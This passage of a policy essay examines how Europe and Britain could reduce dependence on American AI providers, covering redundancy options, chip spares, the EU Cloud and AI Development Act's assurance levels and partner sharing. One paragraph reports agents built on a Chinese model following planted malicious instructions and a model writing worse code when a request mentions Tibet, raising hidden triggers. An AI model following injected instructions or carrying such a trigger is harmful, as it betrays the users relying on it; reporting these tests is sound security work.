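Suppose a country normally uses 100 units of something and would have 80 in a crisis. If the public tolerates a 10% fall, the pressure on the government is 90 minus 80, or 10. If the rival faces pressure of 4, the country makes a concession worth 3. If the public would tolerate a 16% fall instead, the pressure drops to 4 and the rival gains nothing by making the threat. Securing another six units of supply would have the same effect, so public tolerance of shortages can partly replace spare capacity.

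Kranz also weights each product by how angry people would be to lose it, rather than by how much they spend on it. This could matter for AI because millions of people use chatbots that cost them little or nothing, and a government might worry more about their reaction than about that of a few large firms that spend more.

The norm is fixed in this model, but a threat can change it. The June 2026 order angered French politicians of all parties, even though Washington had asked France for nothing. An explicit demand might have made it even harder for a French government to give way. Firms that had built their business on American models would have urged the government to give way, as Hirschman expected, and none of these formulas predicts whether it would have listened to the firms or the politicians.

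## Which forms of redundancy reduce the provider's leverage

A substitute reduces a provider's leverage only if the same decision can't remove both the provider's service and the substitute. Most redundancy in computing is designed for breakdowns and may not help when a customer loses its account. In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had copies of its systems in two places, but both belonged to that account and were deleted with it. Members couldn't log in for about a week. The fund recovered partly because it also kept backups with another provider.

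A customer preparing for a cut-off therefore has to ask who could still withhold each reserve.

| Form of redundancy | Helps against | How soon it helps | Main cost | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted model | One company's cut-off | Minutes if tested, weeks if not | Adapting and testing software twice | Both models, if the companies share a home state |
| Downloaded open-weight model | A cut-off by any model company or its home state | Hours if installed and tested | Machines, and weaker results on hard tasks | New versions and chips |
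| Owned or domestic computing | A cloud company's suspension | At once, if there is spare capacity | Hardware, power and staff | Replacement chips, repairs and updates |
| Foreign provider's local data centre | Damaged cables and some requests for data | At once | Often a higher price | The whole service |
| Portable data and software | Lost files and slow moves | Days to months | Extra storage, fewer special features | The place to move to |
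| Staff who can work without AI | Any cut-off | At once, at lower output | Practice time | Nothing |
| Contract against suspension | The provider's own decision to leave | As fast as the provider or a court acts | Bargaining power or a higher price | Anything the home state orders it to |

### Two American suppliers and one order

Suppose a British insurer reads its claims with Claude and keeps an OpenAI account in reserve. In any year, each company has a 5% chance of cutting the insurer off for its own reasons, and there is a 2% chance that the US government orders both to stop. With Claude alone, the insurer would have a 6.9% chance of losing its model. If the two companies decide independently, the chance of losing both is

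$$1-(1-0.02)(1-0.05^2)\approx 0.022$$

or 2.2%. A third American supplier would only bring it down to 2.0%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the government.

These figures are invented, but a mild version of the problem occurred in June 2026. Fable 5 was already offline when OpenAI agreed on 26 June to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The US Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 9 July, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026). For the last few days of June, an ordinary British customer with accounts at both companies could use neither company's newest model, but lost little because both still offered older ones.

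Now suppose the insurer also runs an open-weight model on its own servers and has tested it on real claims. An order covering both American companies leaves this model working. It makes more mistakes on complicated claims, so the insurer's staff handle those, and most customers notice nothing.

The insurer still needs chips. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, which is probably too high a rate for an insurer's lighter use. At that rate, an insurer that needs 24 chips and has 32 could run for about three years without a replacement (32 × 0.91³ is about 24), provided it can move working chips between servers. That is long enough to look for used chips or another manufacturer, but the insurer has to buy the eight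 spares before the dispute starts.

### What an open-weight model can replace

Nobody can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded, even if it is American, like the gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025. The customer does need suitable hardware, since small models run on ordinary computers but large ones need powerful servers (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Cloud and AI development act*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes if each is stored in four bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the model, and costs several hundred thousand dollars.

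How much a customer loses by using an open-weight model depends on the work. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Most insurers would lose little by reading claims with a model three months behind. But Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models in the simulated network attack. A few months' lag matters most for tasks that only became possible with the newest models, including some of the security work that made Mythos 5 valuable.

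The strongest open-weight models come from China, which brings other risks. A downloaded copy doesn't by itself send data to its developer, but it may still behave badly. In September 2025 CAISI, an American government body that tests AI models, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of tests, and in 27% when the request said the system was for Tibet. CAISI has a national interest in the result, and both tests concern models that are now old. Anyone adopting a new Chinese model would still be sensible to repeat them, though no test can prove that a model has no hidden trigger.

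Some firms may also avoid these models for legal reasons. The United States put the Chinese developer Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025. The listing restricts exports to Zhipu but doesn't prohibit the use of its models. A cautious bank with American business may still avoid them, much as some European firms stopped dealing with people under sanctions.

Companies could also stop releasing new open-weight models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep doing so, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. If they stopped, existing copies would keep working, but hosted models would move further ahead. An open-weight reserve therefore protects a customer very well in the first month of a dispute but less well by the third year.

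### Backups that nobody has tried

Many firms have accounts with several model companies, but there is little direct evidence on how many could move their work from one to another. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that 11% of the teams it surveyed had changed supplier in the previous year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A team can test a backup without switching to it, so these figures show only that few teams had much practice at switching.

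In Wu's study of trading programs, operators installed about a third fewer new programs when OpenAI was down, although rival models were nearly always available. This suggests that most of them had no second model ready, though some may just have decided to wait an hour.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to test their plans for leaving suppliers of important services. For an AI model, a proper test means running real work through the substitute, including the instructions and software tools that staff have spent months adjusting to the old model. A demonstration with a few easy questions would miss most problems.

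Customers also need a recent copy of their data, in a common format, held by someone other than the provider. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, and the government had no copy elsewhere. A customer with no other copy can suffer the same loss if its supplier closes its account. Keeping a copy is relatively cheap, but software is harder to move than data, especially if it relies on functions that only one cloud company offers.

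The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers. A provider can demand at most two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027 it can't charge for switching. These rules help a customer that leaves by choice, but they may not help one whose provider has just received an American order to stop serving it. The law also doesn't create better providers to switch to, as the European Commission concedes in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

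Skilled staff are a form of redundancy that a supplier cannot withhold. In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, in most places within six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the engineers knew how to use them.

An office can keep some of its ability to work without AI by practising. If workers produce 23% less without AI, as the larger field experiments imply, one day a month without it reduces output by about 1%. Managers also learn which jobs their staff can no longer do without AI. But people can't replace a model that does far more work than the staff could. For example, a hospital whose doctors can still write their own notes may have nobody to translate for 200 patients a day.

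### Local machines under foreign control

The number of data centres on a country's soil is a poor measure of its independence. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*. By that estimate, foreign companies or their governments could cut Britain off from all but about one-fortieth of the capacity it hosts. The French AI and Digital Council thinks that hosting data centres might give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington but wouldn't prevent a kill switch.

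American cloud companies have responded with better promises. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to suspend them. Amazon has built a separate European cloud with staff based entirely in the EU, who are meant to be able to run it from their own copy of the code if they lose contact with America.

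These arrangements are more useful than local hosting alone, because someone in Europe would have the code, the machines and some experience of running them. Nobody has tested how long such a service would keep working without updates from the parent company, or whether the parent would allow it to keep running.

Companies also sell "sovereign AI", which usually means a model, a data centre and support packaged for one country. Researchers at Stanford found in 2026 that these products can preserve the dependence they are sold as removing. For example, OpenAI for Germany, announced in September 2025, offers OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German company SAP. Delos runs on Microsoft's technology and Nvidia's chips. German law and German staff protect the data, but the service depends on three American companies for its most important parts.

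A customer can buy such a product for good reasons, such as privacy or convenience, but it reduces the provider's leverage only if the customer gets something it can keep, such as the model's weights, the skill to run them or the right to adapt them. British partnerships with AI companies mostly don't provide this. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) describes them as access agreements that don't build domestic ability, and recommends that Britain insist on knowledge transfer and joint development.

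Contracts can fix smaller problems. A clause requiring ninety days' notice would have given Windsurf time to find more Claude capacity. A customer can also ask for help moving to another provider, for the return of its data, and for a third party to hold a copy of essential software. But even the reported terms of Israel's Nimbus contract wouldn't stop an American supplier from obeying an American order.

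### The EU's four levels

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to deal with some of these risks in the public sector. By the Commission's figures, three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Act would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels", defined in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

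At level 1, a provider must have a legal establishment in the EU and keep its machines and its customers' data there, unless a customer asks otherwise. The provider assesses its own compliance. It may have a foreign owner, as long as the owner's country has no law, like China's, that makes providers report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. An American company's Irish subsidiary could qualify, even though an American order could still shut it down.

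Level 2 requires an outside audit and staff based in the EU. A provider with a foreign owner must show that the owner's government can't interrupt or degrade the service, access customers' data or make the provider apply sanctions that European law doesn't accept. If the service uses foreign software, the provider must block remote features that could disable the service and have a plan for replacing the more sensitive parts. These requirements rule out a kill switch on paper. An auditor can check who holds the code and passwords, but would find it much harder to establish what an American parent company's executives would do if their government threatened them with prison.

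Level 3 deals with that problem by excluding foreign-controlled providers, and it requires staff to be EU citizens. The Commission could exempt companies from approved countries. An approved country must have no measures for forcing a provider to disrupt its service or for impeding the supply of the newest technology. The United States would surely fail that requirement after June 2026.

Level 4 allows no such exception. It also requires that no foreign country or company has effective control over how the software develops. A French company running Microsoft's software under licence might reach level 3, but probably not level 4.

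The annex expressly excludes hardware from every level, so a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia's chips. If the Commission had required European chips, there would probably be no level 4 services. Without that requirement, even the highest level doesn't protect against a chip embargo, although it does protect against a closed account.

Most public bodies would only have to buy level 1 services. Governments would assess which activities help to preserve public order, and those would need level 2, 3 or 4. As part of these assessments, governments would have to consider using several suppliers. If an activity had to move, the government would have up to 12 months to move it. A public body could buy an unrecognised service if no adequate recognised one existed, if nobody suitable had bid in the previous year, or if following the rules would cost too much. Private hospitals and power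 companies could do their own assessments, but wouldn't have to unless the Commission later required it. When public bodies buy innovative AI systems, they would have to give some credit for building up European industry, but that credit couldn't be the deciding factor.

Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion argue in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that this is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European industry grow. Among other things, they object to the public-order test because work that fails it stays at level 1. Their criticism seems right for ordinary office work, which is most of what public bodies buy. The Act could do more for courts and police, if governments classify them strictly and don't overuse the exceptions. The European Parliament's researchers report that many non-EU companies and groups have the opposite concern and consider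 the proposal discriminatory. The Commission's own reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the supporting study a negative second opinion in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but let the proposal proceed.

Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the Act on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), but it was still a proposal a week later. It would apply a year after entering into force, and the first assessments would be due by then. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, a ministry could wait until about the end of 2029 to finish moving. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that President Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, will have left office before many of these measures take effect.

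### Britain's estimate of its losses

The British government first lobbied the Trump administration for an exemption from the June order, but the administration refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain could find itself "cut off at the whim of its partners" and said the government had no coherent framework for technological sovereignty.

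In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of how losing frontier AI models would affect Britain's economy and security, according to *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a blog post by the software company Lumenova AI. The Cabinet Office gave the job to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which was expected to finish within weeks.

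Any figure will depend mostly on what the department assumes Britain loses. Suppose AI has raised output by 20% in work that makes up a tenth of the British economy, which produces roughly £3 trillion a year. Losing all AI would then cost about 1.7% of national output, or £50 billion a year. If users could switch to models that left them only 2% less productive, the loss would be about £6 billion. The estimate therefore depends as much on the substitutes as on the lost models. Neither figure includes the chaos of the first weeks or the harm done when a hospital can't admit patients.

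The government also has a reason to keep the result secret. If it published a large number, Washington would learn how much Britain might concede to avoid a cut-off. Publication might also persuade the Treasury to pay for a reserve.

### Build or bargain

European researchers saw the June order as a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder reports that Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment" for AI, with European countries investing together in models, chip design and efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin also wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models, because the United States can switch its models off at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't produce anything to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment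 in data centres and backed by credible trade threats.

The case for building a European model is that access to American models has been unreliable. A contract with Anthropic doesn't bind the US government, and Britain, a close ally, asked for an exemption and didn't get one. A European model would be subject to European law and, unlike a downloaded American model, could keep improving during a dispute.

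Building a new European company would also be slow and expensive. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen told the same collection of experts that Mistral had "fallen far behind" in the past two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity a new company would need. Hein thinks Europe needs several such companies, which would raise the cost further. They would train their models on Nvidia's chips, at least at first, so Washington could still hold them back.

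Bargaining has worked for the Emirates, although they had to make concessions first and still need a licence for each batch of chips. Europe has more to threaten with, including its market and ASML's machines, but also more exporters who would suffer if the United States retaliated. A host government would have some leverage over data centres because it could deny them permits or power, but the data centres would also put more of Europe's computing under American control.

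British ministers lean towards bargaining. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs in evidence published by UK Parliament that Britain was best placed to build leverage in parts of the AI supply chain instead of making everything itself, and that using weaker models would mean serious compromises in defence. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argues instead that Britain can't rely on allies and should build more of the technology at home.

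I don't think the two sides are as far apart as they sound — 

a buyer gets better terms when it has somewhere else to go. A European model that handled most office work would strengthen Röttger's negotiators even if Mythos stayed well ahead. The real dispute is over how good that model has to be. If customers mostly need a competent substitute, Europe could afford one, and moving a modest share of spending to it would remove much of the American leverage. If they need the best model, as some security teams do, a European substitute might absorb tens of billions of euros and still disappoint them.

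Countries with less money may do better to start with basic security than with either choice. Researchers at the University of Surrey report that recorded AI-assisted attacks have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services exposed to the internet. They argue that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure currently buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model. Basic security also makes losing a model like Mythos 5 less dangerous.

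### Whether partners would share

If Washington cut off one European country, its neighbours could in principle share what they had. The historical evidence on whether they would is mixed. In October 1973 Arab oil producers embargoed the Netherlands for supporting Israel, while treating Britain and France as friendly. Britain and France refused to share oil openly, for fear of losing that status. The Dutch got through the winter largely because oil companies quietly redirected supplies from elsewhere. The next year a group of industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to hold emergency stocks and share oil if one of them lost more than 7% of its supply.

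Sharing worked better in April 2022, when Russia's Gazprom stopped supplying gas to Poland and Bulgaria and their neighbours helped replace it. But a country can pass on gas it has bought, while it can't store or resell access to a hosted model without the provider's consent. Under a rule like the June 2026 order, which covered intermediaries, a German ministry that let French colleagues use its account would put its own access at risk.

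Partners could share public computers running open-weight or European models. The proposed Act would set up a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies could lend each other computing capacity at no more than cost. The lender would have to own the hardware, directly or through a company it controls, so it couldn't pass on capacity rented from Amazon. But membership would be voluntary, and the proposal doesn't oblige anyone to help a member that has been cut off. Lenders would also need spare machines, which are scarce when demand for AI is high.

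The Act would also let the Commission buy cloud services, software and AI systems for several countries at once. A joint contract could treat suspending service to one country as suspending it to all of them, and set penalties accordingly. This would make a company more reluctant to drop a small customer. It wouldn't override an American order to suspend service, though it might give the company a stronger reason to lobby against one.

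The EU can retaliate through its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It allows the EU to restrict another country's trade, investment or access to public contracts if that country uses economic pressure to force a policy change. Member governments decide by qualified majority in the Council, so one frightened government can't block it. In January 2026 President Macron called for using it when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. Trump dropped the threat within days, but stock markets had also fallen and NATO had opened talks, so it is hard to know what changed his mind.

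The instrument is poorly suited to an AI cut-off. It applies only to attempts to influence a decision, and Washington asked nothing of Europe in June 2026. It is also too slow for a cut-off like that of Fable 5, which was back in nineteen days. The Commission normally has four months to investigate, the Council another eight to ten weeks to decide, and the Commission up to six months to prepare a response. The instrument would be more useful in a long dispute with an open demand, or as a threat that Washington takes into account beforehand.

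Suppose ten countries would each lose 5 without American models, and Washington makes a demand of one of them that would leave it 3 worse off. On its own, the country gives in. If the other nine lend it machines and models that replace 3 of the 5, it would lose only 2 in a cut-off, so it refuses. Each of the nine gives up 0.4 by lending, which is worthwhile if they can expect the same help later. But if Washington threatens to cut off anyone who helps, each helper risks losing 5 as well and may find a reason to stay out, as Britain and France did in 1973. A promise to share is therefore most believable if it takes effect automatically and covers something Washington can't withdraw, such as machines the partners already own.
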